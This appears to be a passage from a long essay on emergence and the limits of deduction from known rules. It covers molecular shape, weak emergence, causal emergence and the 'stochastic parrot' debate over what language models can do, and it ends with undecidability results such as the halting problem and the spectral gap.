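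Heavier molecules invert more slowly. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape as ammonia and weighs twice as much, and it inverts at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, must in theory invert eventually, but nobody had observed it doing so at a measurable rate. For a sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, Anderson thinks it no longer makes sense to expect inversion. Every sugar molecule from a living organism spirals the same way, although the laws of physics are symmetric between left and right.

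The same laws govern ammonia and sugar, but physicists need an even mixture of two shapes to describe ammonia and only a single fixed shape to describe sugar. Anderson challenges his readers to predict even the ammonia inversion from quantum mechanics without first thinking of the molecule's pyramid shape. He also reports that physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some cold materials, for 30 years before anyone explained it.

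These cases show how much work remains after the laws are known, but they don't show that the work is impossible. Some philosophers of chemistry argue for a stronger conclusion. Seifert (2022) writes in *Open questions on emergence in chemistry* that strong emergence is the main form of emergence that people have defended in chemistry, particularly for molecular structure. *The strong emergence of molecular structure* sets out the argument of one defender, Robin Hendry. The full quantum equation for a molecule contains only the properties of the particles and the forces between them, but chemists almost never solve it. Instead, they solve a simpler equation in which they have already assigned positions to the nuclei. Hendry concludes that molecular structure has causal powers beyond those in the full equation.

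Anderson's series of molecules suggests a less drastic conclusion. The full equation allows a heavy, lopsided molecule to keep its shape for an extremely long time, which for a chemist is equivalent to a fixed shape. The equation doesn't explain why each sugar molecule is found in one shape or the other and never in an even mixture of both, but that seems to be part of the wider puzzle about quantum measurement.

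### Results that only simulation can reach

Anderson's examples concern what is hard for physicists. Mark Bedau, a philosopher who works on artificial life, wanted a definition of weak emergence that does not depend on anyone's limitations. He calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules for the parts and the external conditions, but only by simulation. The external conditions are the starting state, anything that later enters or leaves the system, and the outcomes of chance events. Simulating means applying the rules to the parts step by step to see whether the state appears.

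The later states of some systems can be calculated without running them. Bedau (2002), in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, describes Spreading Life, a relative of the Game of Life in which a cell comes on if at least one neighbour was on, and then stays on forever. A single cell grows into a square with sides of 2n + 1 cells after n ticks, so (2n + 1)² cells are on. After 1,000 ticks, that is 4,004,001 cells. Nobody has found a comparable formula for the R pentomino under Conway's rules, so the only known way to learn that it settles down after 1,103 ticks is to run it.

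More computing power would not remove this difference. Bedau imagines a calculator as powerful as Laplace's hypothetical intellect. It would finish the 1,103 ticks almost instantly, but it would still have to compute each one.

Under Bedau's definition, a state is weakly emergent only if no short cut exists, whether or not anyone has looked for one. This is awkward because the absence of short cuts is hard to prove. If someone found a formula for the R pentomino tomorrow, its settling down would turn out never to have been weakly emergent. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports the objection that the definition is therefore about knowledge and not about the world. Bedau answers that he means the derivations that exist, not the ones people have discovered, and that the existence of a derivation is a formal fact. This is a fair answer, though it makes weak emergence a fact about what follows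 from the rules and adds nothing to the grid itself.

Bedau also accepts that short cuts come in degrees. In one variant of Life, a cell stays on only if exactly three neighbours were on, instead of two or three. He filled a 50 by 50 area at random, with 30% of the cells on, and within 14 ticks the variant had reduced the pattern to seven small, stable or repeating clusters. He reports that every other starting pattern collapses in much the same way. So anyone can predict the general outcome without a simulation, even if predicting the exact positions of the clusters requires one. Under Conway's rules, the same starting pattern was still changing after 700 ticks.

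### When a high-level description earns its place

Even when a simulation gives the right answer, it may not explain much. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1974 that sciences such as economics and psychology describe regularities that physics would miss. His best-known example is Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good. Every payment is a physical event, but payments made with coins, notes, cheques or strings of shells have nothing interesting in common physically. A bridge law for "money" would have to link it to an open-ended list, "coin or note or shell or ...", and Fodor denied that such a list belongs in a law of physics. He concluded that Gresham's law does not reduce to a physical law.

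In *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience*, Butterfield (2011) rejects this argument from multiple realisability and endorses a reply by the philosopher Elliott Sober. Sober argued that the physical story of each payment still explains that payment. Whether one prefers a single general explanation or many detailed ones depends on what one wants an explanation for. Butterfield understands emergence as behaviour that is novel and robust compared with that of the parts, and he argues that behaviour can be emergent in this sense even if it can be deduced from a theory of the parts.

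Fodor's argument seems to explain why economists needn't wait for physicists better than it shows that a complete physics would leave out economic facts. It also gives a reason for caution in judging what a system can do. If many different mechanisms can produce the same ability, a system that lacks one of them may still have the ability.

But people can invent high-level groupings at will. Someone could define a "blurge" as anything that is either a coin or a wet Tuesday, but the term would not help any science. Dennett's "Real Patterns" contains a test for separating useful groupings from useless ones. In his account, a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data shorter than a complete list, whether or not anyone has found it.

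A picture of 100 by 100 cells, each black or white, takes 10,000 bits to list cell by cell. If the picture shows ten regular stripes, one sentence can describe it. If 100 cells are then flipped at random, a description can give the stripes and list the exceptions at 14 bits per position, or about 1,400 bits altogether. That is much shorter than the full list, so by this test the stripes are still there. But if a separate coin toss decides each cell's colour, no description is likely to be much shorter than the list, and there is no pattern to find.

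The test matters most when the short description also predicts, since compression alone could just summarise the past. Carroll and Parola use Dennett's example of a centre of mass. The Earth contains roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms, but an astronomer can predict its path round the Sun from the position and momentum of its centre of mass and those of the other bodies in the solar system. Discarding nearly all the information about a system normally ruins a forecast. For example, an astronomer with exact data on only a random handful of the Earth's atoms would predict its path very badly. That a few particular numbers are enough is a fact about the solar system, and not just about what astronomers find convenient.

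The test still allows two people to find different patterns in the same data, one simple with many exceptions and the other detailed with few, and Dennett accepts that both may be real.

### What "weak" means to different authors

Carroll and Parola turn this idea into a classification that doesn't mention surprise. They start with a low-level theory and a high-level theory, each with its own states and its own rule for how states change over time. A map Φ takes each low-level state a to the high-level state that summarises it. The high-level theory emerges if

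Φ(E_low(a)) = E_high(Φ(a))

where E_low and E_high move a state forward by the same amount of time. In words, it makes no difference whether you run the detailed theory and then summarise, or summarise and then run the simpler theory. For a lone glider, you can compute every cell for four ticks and read off where the glider is, or read off where it is now and add one diagonal step. In practice the match is often only approximate, or holds only under certain conditions.

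They then sort cases by the kind of map:

- **Type 0** doesn't require the low-level theory to have separate parts. Classical mechanics emerges from quantum mechanics in this way.
- **Type 1** builds each high-level part from a local group of low-level parts. In type 1a the map has a short formula, as with a centre of mass. In type 1b it doesn't, and someone has to list which arrangements count.
- **Type 2** includes high-level things that have no particular location among the parts, such as a treaty between countries.
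- **Type 3** adds new variables that the low-level states do not fix. This corresponds to strong emergence.

Every type before type 3 counts as weak emergence. Chalmers uses "weak" for high-level truths that are unexpected given the low-level principles, and in notes from 1990 he calls emergence "a psychological property". Bedau requires that the high-level facts be derivable only by simulation. These definitions classify the same grid of cells differently.

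Gliders are unexpected to someone who has only read the rules, so they are weakly emergent in Chalmers's sense. But a glider's shape repeats after four ticks, and from then on anyone can state its position at any later time without simulating it. By Bedau's definition, the motion of a lone glider is therefore not weakly emergent, or only barely. Carroll and Parola put the glider in type 1b because they think its definition can't be much shorter than a list of its shapes, though that list has only sixteen five-cell patterns, four for each of four directions.

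The R pentomino is the opposite case. Bedau uses the fact that it stops growing as an example of weak emergence. But the number of cells that are on doesn't determine its own next value, so it isn't a high-level theory by Carroll and Parola's test. For example, three cells in a row become another row of three, while three cells far apart all turn off.

Calling an ability "weakly emergent" can mean that people didn't foresee it, that no calculation could have found it faster than running the system, or that a simpler description predicts it well. The third meaning is nearly the opposite of the second, since a simpler description that predicts well is a kind of shortcut. Krakauer and colleagues' minimum requirement for emergence, a compressed description that still predicts, fits the third meaning.

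### Whether the large scale can carry more information

In all these accounts, the high-level description is useful because leaving out information does little harm. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel made the more surprising claim that a large-scale description of a system can carry more information about causes than the most detailed description possible. He called this causal emergence.

His measure, effective information, is the number of bits a system's starting state gives about its state one step later, when the starting state is set at random with every possible state equally likely. In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, Aaronson illustrates it with a system that has eight states. States 1 to 7 all lead to state 1, and state 8 leads to itself.

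If all eight starting states are equally likely, the system ends in state 1 with probability 7/8 and in state 8 with probability 1/8. Since the start determines the end, the effective information is

(7/8) × log₂(8/7) + (1/8) × log₂(8) ≈ 0.54 bits

Now group states 1 to 7 together as A and call state 8 B. A always leads to A, and B always leads to B. If A and B are equally likely at the start, the effective information is

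(1/2) × log₂(2) + (1/2) × log₂(2) = 1 bit

The coarse description appears to be almost twice as informative as the exact one.

Aaronson objects that the two calculations use different starting probabilities. When all eight states are equally likely, A has a probability of 7/8, not 1/2, and the coarse description also gives 0.54 bits. If state 8 instead has a probability of 1/2 and the other seven states share the rest, the exact description also gives 1 bit. Once the probabilities match, the exact state can never be less informative, because anyone who knows it can work out whether the system is in A or B.

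Hoel replies that effective information measures what happens when an experimenter intervenes, and that an experimenter may intervene on the large scale. He compares this measure with Shannon's channel capacity, the most information a channel can carry if the sender chooses the inputs well. The comparison seems to help Aaronson more than Hoel. A sender who can set the exact state can use states 1 and 8 equally often and transmit a full bit, so the detailed description has at least as much capacity as the coarse one. The calculation does show that most of the detail in the exact state makes no difference to the outcome. That is a good reason to give the cause as "the system was in A", much as Yablo would say that the pigeon pecked because the square was red.

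Hoel responded in 2017, and Aaronson stood by his objection. In 2022 Renzo Comolatti and Hoel reported causal emergence under more than a dozen measures of causation, so the effect isn't peculiar to one formula, although the question about starting probabilities arises for any measure that sets them separately at each scale. In 2023 Lionel Barnett and Anil Seth instead looked for large-scale variables whose future can be predicted as well from their own past alone as from that past plus all the small-scale data. This lets them identify independent high-level descriptions without claiming that those descriptions contain extra information.

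In 2025 Hoel published a revised theory, *Causal Emergence 2.0*, which divides a system's causal workings among its scales and calculates what each one contributes. How to make that division is a real question about explanation. But the eight-state example still supports Aaronson on prediction, because someone who knows the exact state and the rules can predict everything that the coarse description predicts.

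## Two views of language models: "only predicting the next word" and "judge it by what it does"

Someone with a language model's weights, its input and a record of its random choices could calculate every answer it gives. People who argue about chatbots usually know only roughly how developers train them and have seen only some of what they do. Those who hold the deflationary view think the design or training is enough to show that a language model lacks understanding, reasoning or similar abilities. Their opponents think nobody can tell without studying the trained system.

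### The octopus argument

Two computational linguists worked out the most careful version of the deflationary view. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system that learns only from the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) Form is whatever one can observe of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language:

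M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, and I is the set of communicative intents, meaning people's purposes in using those expressions. "Open the window!" paired with the wish to have a real window opened is one member of M. By this definition, understanding an expression means recovering the intent from it. Text contains many expressions but no intents.

They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English and has never seen either island, but he is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time he can predict B's replies with great accuracy. One day he cuts the cable and starts answering A himself.

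He gets through the small talk easily. Then A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks how to improve it. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so he sends "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that in similar exchanges. A may be happy with this, but only because she reads a meaning into it. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. The octopus would give himself away at this point, but the bear eats A before she notices the deception.

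However clever the octopus is and however long he listens, nothing on the cable connects the words to coconuts or bears. Bender and Koller make the same point about the programming language Java. Suppose a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub but never sees any of it run. They think it would be ridiculous to expect this model to execute a program, because its training data doesn't include what programs do.

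The Java case is less clear than it looks. Programmers write tests for their code, with lines such as `assertEquals(square(3), 9)`, which states that the function `square` should give 9 when its input is 3. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn from such lines, but they say its developers would first have to equip it to recognise and interpret them. *To Dissect an Octopus*, a 2020 analysis of the debate, argues that this seems unnecessary, because the model already has to predict the number after the comma, and working out the function is a good way to do that.

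The same analysis also covers how little contact with the world might be enough to learn what a word means. Suppose the octopus has worked out from the messages how every colour word ranks from light to dark, from warm to cool and from saturated to washed out, but doesn't know what any of these colours or qualities look like. He then comes ashore, and A shows him what "light", "warm" and "saturated" mean. He can now pick out lavender, although he has never been shown anything lavender. It seems most natural to say that he learned the word partly under water and partly on land. If so, text contributed a good deal to his grasp of its meaning.

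People often forget that Bender and Koller also limited their claim to systems trained only to predict text. They allow that a system could learn some meaning from photographs or from records of whether a conversation succeeded. Developers now train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which seem to be a signal of this kind, and many chatbots accept images. So the 2020 argument, even if sound, may not apply to the products people usually have in mind when they cite it.

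The paper makes one firm prediction about ability. Its appendix says that completing the phrase "Three plus five equals" is beyond GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and arguably beyond "any pure LM". The appendix gives five attempts by GPT-2, which answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. *To Dissect an Octopus* reports that the writer Gwern Branwen then tried the paper's arithmetic prompts on GPT-3, a larger model with the same training goal, and it got them right, so the prediction failed the same year. The analysis also points out that the octopus story was meant as an illustration and not as a test, which is a reasonable defence of the bear example but not of the arithmetic prediction.

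### The stochastic parrot

In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots" ("stochastic" means involving chance), which became the slogan of the deflationary view. Their paper was mainly about the dangers of building ever larger models. They described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together" sequences of words from its training data, based on how likely they are to combine, "but without any reference to meaning".

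In *Stochastic Parrots*, a look back after five years, Bender (2026) writes that she has been following the phrase on social media, at first out of a linguist's interest in how a new coinage develops. The phrase describes language models but gives no reason to accept the description, so it can't show on its own that a model is unable to do something. Whether the description is accurate depends on what counts as "reference to meaning", and it was probably accurate for the models of 2021 by the octopus paper's definition.

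However, Bender has also made claims that are easy to test. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'* reports a November 2024 lecture in which she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared these systems to a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives random answers. Taken literally, this is false. Someone who guesses at 100 questions with four options each will get about 25 right, and the probability of getting 90 or more is less than one in 10⁴⁰. According to Millière and Buckner, leading models match or beat people on tests of graduate-level science. She may have meant that training aims at plausible text and truth is only a side effect. That is a much better claim, but people can still rely on a side effect that happens regularly enough.

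*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 essay, finds at least seven different claims behind the slogan. Some are about ability, such as the claim that a model's skills will collapse on unfamiliar problems. Others are about consciousness, or about whether anyone can hold a model responsible for what it says. The essay argues that the slogan persists because a critic who loses the argument over one claim can move to another without noticing the change.

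The crudest of the seven is that a language model is a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. The essay rejects this outright, a little too quickly, because a model that reads at most 1,000 tokens at a time does fit the definition if each possible stretch of text counts as a separate state. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ such stretches, and the definition allows any next-token probabilities for each of them, so calling the model a Markov chain rules out almost nothing.

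### From how it works to what it cannot do

Other writers use the same descriptions to reach conclusions about ability. In a June 2025 essay in The Atlantic, Tyler Austin Harper wrote that language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all", and that they produce writing without thinking, by guessing which word is likely to come next. The journalist Kelsey Piper quotes him in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, and says that he has since promoted the essay as a rebuttal to the claim that AI will soon transform employment. Unlike the conclusion about the octopus, this one concerns what work the systems will be able to do.

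The inference seems to run like this:

1. Training rewards a language model for predicting the next token.
2. So all the model does is predict the next token.
3. A system that only predicts the next token cannot reason.
4. So the model cannot reason.

Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy and find two mistakes in the step from 1 to 2. The first is overlooking the later training, in which developers optimise the model for things other than predicting text. The second is treating the goal that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does.

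Piper focuses on the later training. She installed the base version of GPT-2, which has had only the first stage of training, and typed "who was the president in 1880". It continued the sentence with invented details about the president's career instead of answering. When she asked for the answer in iambic pentameter, it produced a passage about a Mrs Taylor and her letters. Claude, a model from the company Anthropic, attempts the verse, although its training text must have contained few if any examples of such an exchange. Piper also notes that a chatbot will write something deliberately improbable if a user asks for it, which would be unexpected from a system that could only give the most likely continuation.

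One weakness of her comparison, which she partly admits, is that GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so the contrast with Claude reflects size as well as later training. She also says that almost all the intelligent behaviour of these systems comes from the later stages of training. A reader commented under the essay that nearly all the information in a chatbot is already in its base model, and that a chatbot still works by predicting tokens at every stage. The reader has a point, since Millière and Buckner themselves say that a model trained only to predict text may learn to translate or to solve mathematical problems. If the deflationary inference failed only because of later training, it would still hold for base models.

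The argument fails against base models too, because "all the model does is predict the next token" can mean two things. The first is that the model's only output is a set of probabilities for the next token. This is true, but then step 3 needs support, because some tokens are hard to predict without reasoning. Suppose a text reads "7,919 × 6,841 =" and the answer appears nowhere in the training data. To predict well, a model has to give high probability to the tokens that spell out 54,173,879. A model that could do this reliably for products it had never seen would be multiplying by some method.

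The sentence can also mean that the model gets its probabilities without doing anything that deserves to be called reasoning. Step 3 is then obviously true, but step 2 no longer follows from step 1. The training goal specifies which predictions get a low loss, but not how the model arrives at them. The model might memorise, use a crude rule of thumb or carry out a calculation, and one has to examine it to find out which. The inference looks convincing only if the word "only" has its harmless meaning in step 2 and its strong meaning in step 3.

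None of this shows that any model reasons. A base model can also fail to learn multiplication and still have a high loss on lines that require it after training, as evidently happened with GPT-2 and three plus five.

### "A brain is just atoms"

Many people answer the deflationary view by applying it to the people who hold it. Aaronson asks those who call a chatbot "justa" predictor what they themselves are "justa". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". *Wet Bags of Atoms Teaching Sand to Think* (2026) argues that describing you as just a collection of atoms obeying the laws of physics is accurate but useless for understanding your memories or decisions. It argues that dismissing a chatbot as "just next-token prediction" is the same error.

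This parity reply gives a counterexample to the assumption that a system cannot reason if its smallest parts follow simple mechanical rules. A believer in strong emergence could object that brains have some extra power, but would then need evidence for it.

A rock is also just atoms, though, and it can't reason. Since "just atoms" is true of both a physicist and a rock, it isn't evidence for or against reasoning. The parity reply therefore removes a bad reason for denying that a chatbot can reason, but leaves open whether it can. *Wet Bags* goes further when it refers to the capabilities that emerge from token prediction. That may well be true of the model it names, Claude Opus 4.6, but the evidence has to come from the model's work, since the comparison with atoms would apply equally well to a chatbot that produced gibberish.

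The reply "you are a parrot too" also doesn't address the octopus argument. Bender and Koller object to what the octopus had to learn from, not to his being made of simple parts, and they grant him a superb brain. People learn words while looking at and handling the things the words refer to, often with someone else who is attending to the same thing. The paper cites studies in which infants picked up the sounds of Mandarin from a person in the room but not from television. Tyson, in *LLM?*, reports that Bender thinks Altman totally missed the point of the parrot paper, presumably in part because of this difference in how people learn. The studies are of children, who encounter far fewer words than a language model does, so they don't settle what a different learner could extract from text, and neither does the reply.

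The comparison is also mismatched because "just atoms" describes what a brain is made of, while "predicts the next token" describes the form of a chatbot's output. The chatbot counterpart of "just atoms" would be "just electrons moving in a chip". The human counterpart of "predicts the next token" would be something like saying that a novelist at a keyboard only ever chooses the next character to type. This is true of every novelist, good or bad, so nobody would use it to estimate how coherent the plot is.

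The word-suggestion feature on an old phone, GPT-2 and GPT-3 all predict the next word. The phone feature can't write a paragraph that makes sense. GPT-2 could, but it couldn't add three and five, and GPT-3 could do both. "It only predicts the next word" is equally true of all three, so it can't explain why their abilities differed. I find this argument more persuasive than the comparison with brains, because it doesn't depend on how similar brains and computers are.

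### Arguments from how a system came about

A more sophisticated deflationary argument accepts that the behaviour is impressive and offers another explanation for it. If a student gives a perfect answer and you then learn that she had seen the answer key, you stop treating the answer as evidence of skill. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call reasoning of this type etiological, because it relies on the causal history of the system or of its outputs. They distinguish four forms:

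| | No need to assume a mental state | A mental state is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| **Because of the training** | A model reports feelings because its training text is full of such reports. | Understanding comes only from talking with other speakers, which a model has never done. |
| **Because of the mechanism** | What looks like an assertion is a successful token prediction, so there is no need for beliefs. | Pain requires a body, and a model's outputs come from multiplying matrices. |

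An argument in the middle column works only if its alternative explanation competes with the mental one and is better. Grzankowski and colleagues think the two explanations often don't compete. Most people accept that a nerve signal and a decision can both explain why someone raised an arm. Anyone who holds that matrix multiplication excludes reasoning in a chatbot must either say the same about neurons and people or explain the difference. Arguments that appeal to training have the same problem. "Predicting the next token of varied text" covers an enormous number of tasks, including problems in logic. To complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a system has to find the conclusion. Learning to predict such text is one way a system might learn to reason.

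Even where two explanations do compete, the simpler one is better only if it explains as much. To test whether children can keep track of what other people believe, psychologists tell them a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. They then ask where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know the marble was moved. If a language model answers correctly, we can say that it was predicting the next token, but we could say the same if it had answered "the box". The hypothesis that the model can keep track of what people believe could be proved wrong, because it implies that the model will also succeed with other stories of this kind. Yudkowsky criticized "it is emergent" for fitting every possible result, and "it only predicts the next token" has the same defect.

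A defender of the deflationary view could make a more specific claim, such as that the model has memorised the Sally story and will fail if the details change. Grzankowski and colleagues agree that this makes a prediction, but they point out that the prediction comes from the hypothesis of shallow matching. Training on next-token prediction is compatible with both shallow matching and real skill. They seem to be right. The example of the student with the answer key is convincing because we know she saw those particular answers, and it would be less convincing if we knew only that she had read a lot of books.

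They make an exception for reports of experience. A system trained on millions of descriptions of joy and pain would produce similar descriptions whether or not it felt anything, so the training explains the reports and removes most of their value as evidence of feeling. Training may also explain how a model came to multiply, but its correct answers are still evidence that it can.

The arguments in the right-hand column need even more support. The parrot paper says that a language model's text has no basis in communicative intent or in any model of the reader's state of mind, because the training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a system might learn to represent what people want while predicting what they write, especially when its training rewards answers that people prefer. They add that cognitive scientists still disagree about what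 understanding requires and whether a mind needs a body.

A missing history can make an ability unlikely but can't rule it out, as the example of the copied chess grandmaster shows. Meaning may instead depend on history, as the authorship of a painting does. So even if an argument from history showed that a model's words have no meaning of their own, we would learn nothing from it about how useful the words will be.

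### Disagreements that good performance would not end

Bender and Koller come close to accepting this separation. They consider translation systems that learn from separate texts in two languages, with no matched translations. They write that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, it might follow that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That position is consistent, but it means "it doesn't understand Portuguese" is no longer a reason to expect poor translations from Portuguese.

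Elsewhere in the paper they do make a prediction about performance, which is that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". As *To Dissect an Octopus* points out, this means only that some such test exists. A model could pass a thousand tests without disproving the prediction, because it might still fail a more sensitive one. The prediction is therefore of little use to someone who wants to know whether a model can do a particular job.

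Philosophers who think that a model's words do have meaning also rely on theories that don't depend on how well the model performs. Someone who thinks that Timbuktu is in China is still talking about the city in Mali. On a view that goes back to Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, this is because a chain of earlier speakers connects the name to the place. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that a language model could join such chains, since its words come from people who belonged to them. But Kripke required each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did, and it is unclear whether a language model can intend anything. Some philosophers drop this requirement. Others think that a design that reproduces human usage can take the place of that intention. Whether Mandelkern and Linzen are right doesn't depend on how good a chatbot's advice is.

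A rival theory holds that a concept's meaning comes from its connections with other concepts, which ties meaning more closely to what a system can do. "Perpetual motion machine," for example, means something although no such machine exists. Piantadosi and Hill argue that text is a rich source of evidence about these connections. Critics doubt that statistical correlations between words amount to the right connections. Testing a system's inferences would bear on that doubt but might not remove it.

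"Reasoning" also has a social sense. Some philosophers hold that to reason is to give reasons to others and be answerable for them. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* treats this as a version of the parrot claim that better models could not refute, since a system might get every inference right and still have no standing as a member of a community. That standing matters if a chatbot gives legal advice and someone has to take the blame for a mistake. But it is a matter of status, which can change without any change in ability, as when a lawyer loses her licence but still knows the law.

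Piper suspects that some critics who talk about token prediction are thinking of consciousness. She asks why critics who define intelligence as conscious intelligence, and are sure that machines lack consciousness, bring up token prediction at all. Her own argument is about the work these systems do. While she was writing, Claude installed GPT-2 on her laptop within five minutes and, in another window, was modifying a video game for her. When the game crashed, Claude found her screenshot of the error message, worked out what had gone wrong and fixed it. A Claude model saved one of her readers almost no time, because its subtle bugs took so long to track down. Both accounts are anecdotes, but they are relevant to the question of what the system can do.

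Grzankowski and colleagues propose a way to separate these questions. On some accounts, a belief is just an internal state that represents something as being so and guides behaviour in the usual way. A chatbot could have beliefs in this thin sense, and whether it does is an empirical question. Consciousness requires much more, and they advise greater caution about it. A critic could reply that the thin account leaves out what makes something a belief. The two sides might then agree about every answer the chatbot will ever give, and about the internal states that produce those answers, and disagree only about whether to call those states beliefs.

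## What can be worked out from a complete set of rules

The deflationary view assumes that someone who knows how a system works can tell what it is able to do, and mathematicians can examine that assumption. Even if you know every rule and the exact starting state, three separate obstacles can prevent you from working out what happens.

The simplest obstacle to working out what a complete set of rules implies is that the calculation can be too long to finish, even when physicists know how to do it. A full description of n two-state quantum particles generally takes 2ⁿ numbers, so 300 particles need about 10⁹⁰ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

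There may also be no shortcut for predicting a system's later states. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if finding its state after a million steps takes about as much work as running it for a million steps. This is close to Bedau's definition of weak emergence. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, report Wolfram's suggestion that irreducibility is the underlying reason we have trouble understanding complex systems. The work may still be small, since a laptop can quickly run a small pattern for a million steps.

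Finally, for some kinds of question, no procedure gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs.

### The halting problem

The best-known question of this kind is whether a computer program will ever stop. A program of a few lines can try positive whole numbers in turn, looking for a solution to aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ with n greater than 2, and stop if it finds one. Each step is easy to understand, but the program runs forever only if Fermat's last theorem is true, which mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove.

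Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program halts. The proof in Tachikawa (2022), in *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that someone has written a program H that is always right. Given the text of any program and an input for it, H outputs "halts" or "runs forever".
2. Use H to write another program, D. Given the text of a program P, D uses H to check what P would do with its own text as input. If H outputs "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", D halts.
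3. Now give D its own text. If D halts, then H must have output "runs forever", so H was wrong. If D loops, then H must have output "halts", and it was wrong again.

So H cannot exist. The argument doesn't depend on speed or memory, so better computers will not help. If a program halts, anyone who runs it for long enough will find out, but no amount of waiting can confirm that a program will run forever.

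*More Really is Different* (Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues, 2008) cites Rice's theorem, which bears more directly on ability. According to the theorem, no general method can answer, for every program, a question about which outputs the program gives for which inputs, unless the answer is the same for all programs. For example, no procedure can decide for every program whether it squares its input. A complete description of a program therefore provides no general way to work out what the program can or can't do.

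### Why the Game of Life inherits the problem

The rules of Life only turn cells on and off, but people can use them to build a computer. The pattern that won Conway's $50 prize fires a steady stream of gliders. A glider in a stream can stand for 1 and a gap for 0. Two gliders that meet at right angles with the right timing destroy each other, so when a stream carrying data crosses a full stream, each 1 removes a glider from the full stream and each 0 lets one through. The full stream then carries the data with its 1s and 0s swapped, which is the logical operation NOT. Other collisions provide AND and OR. A small block of cells can store a number as its distance from the rest of the machine. Well-aimed gliders can push the block away or pull it back, and on an unlimited grid that distance has no upper limit.

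With these parts, a builder can make a pattern that runs any program, a property called universality. The builder can also arrange for the pattern to send a glider down an otherwise empty path if the program halts. No procedure can decide, for every pattern, whether a glider will ever pass a given point, because applying it to these patterns would solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do. The same holds for deciding whether a pattern will eventually die out.

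This limit applies only to questions about what will *ever* happen, and only to methods that must work for every pattern. Anyone can compute the grid at any given tick, and for some patterns the long-term outcome is known too. A lone glider will travel forever, and the R pentomino is known to settle down. A program that looks for exceptions to Fermat's last theorem will never find one, though proving the theorem was very hard.

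Some individual cases do resist proof. Tachikawa describes a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics. If those axioms are consistent, the program will run forever, but by a theorem of Kurt Gödel nobody can prove this from the axioms. Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson wrote out a variant with 7,910 internal states. A person could read that machine's entire rule table and still be unable to prove from the standard axioms whether it halts.

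### The same limit in physics

Weather forecasts fail because small errors in the starting data grow quickly in a chaotic atmosphere. Undecidability is a different limit on prediction, because even a being that knew a system's state perfectly could not fully grasp its future (Quanta Magazine, 2025). *Undecidability in Physics* (Perales-Eceiza, Cubitt and colleagues, 2024) dates the first examples in physics mostly to the 1980s and early 1990s.

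Gu and colleagues set out to strengthen Anderson's case in "More Is Different". They used the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet in which each point on a grid has a spin of 0 or 1 and interacts only with its neighbours. The arrangement with the lowest energy is called the ground state. With the right interactions, a ground state can carry out logic. Suppose that two neighbouring spins contribute the energy

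2s₁s₂ − s₁ − s₂

This equals 0 if the spins are the same and −1 if they differ. In the ground state, s₂ is therefore the opposite of s₁, which is the operation NOT again. Larger blocks of spins can perform any other logical operation. Gu and colleagues cover an infinite lattice with such blocks, so that each row of blocks computes the next step of a cellular automaton. A magnetic field along one edge sets the automaton's starting pattern, and the ground state then contains its whole history, with one time step in each row of blocks.

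They also insert large blocks of spins. The spins in each block are all 1 if a particular cell of the automaton is on, and all 0 if it is off. These blocks dominate the average over the lattice, so anyone who knew the magnetisation (the proportion of spins that are 1) could work out how often the automaton's cells are on over its whole history. No general method can compute that frequency for a universal automaton, so no general method can compute the magnetisation from the interactions.

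Gu and colleagues infer that the laws governing such large-scale quantities cannot be deduced from first principles, and that a "theory of everything" might not explain everything. This inference goes further than the proof, which shows only that no single method can solve every lattice of this type. They accept that physicists can solve many of them.

They also show that, for some particular lattice, nobody can prove what the magnetisation is. Read literally, the definition of strong emergence covers this case, since nobody could deduce the high-level fact even in principle. But the interactions still fix every spin, and no new force or law is at work. A being who could inspect infinitely many spins at once would see the magnetisation. Broad claimed that nature contains extra laws for wholes, and the lack of a finite proof doesn't support that claim.

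*Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) proves a similar result about a quantum system's spectral gap, which is the energy difference between its ground state and the next state up. Whether there is a gap determines much of how a material behaves at low temperatures. The system in the proof is a square grid of particles whose interactions follow the same pattern everywhere, and the grid is allowed to grow without limit. For every whole number n, the paper specifies interactions that give the system a gap of at least 1 if a certain universal program halts on input n, and no gap if the program runs forever.

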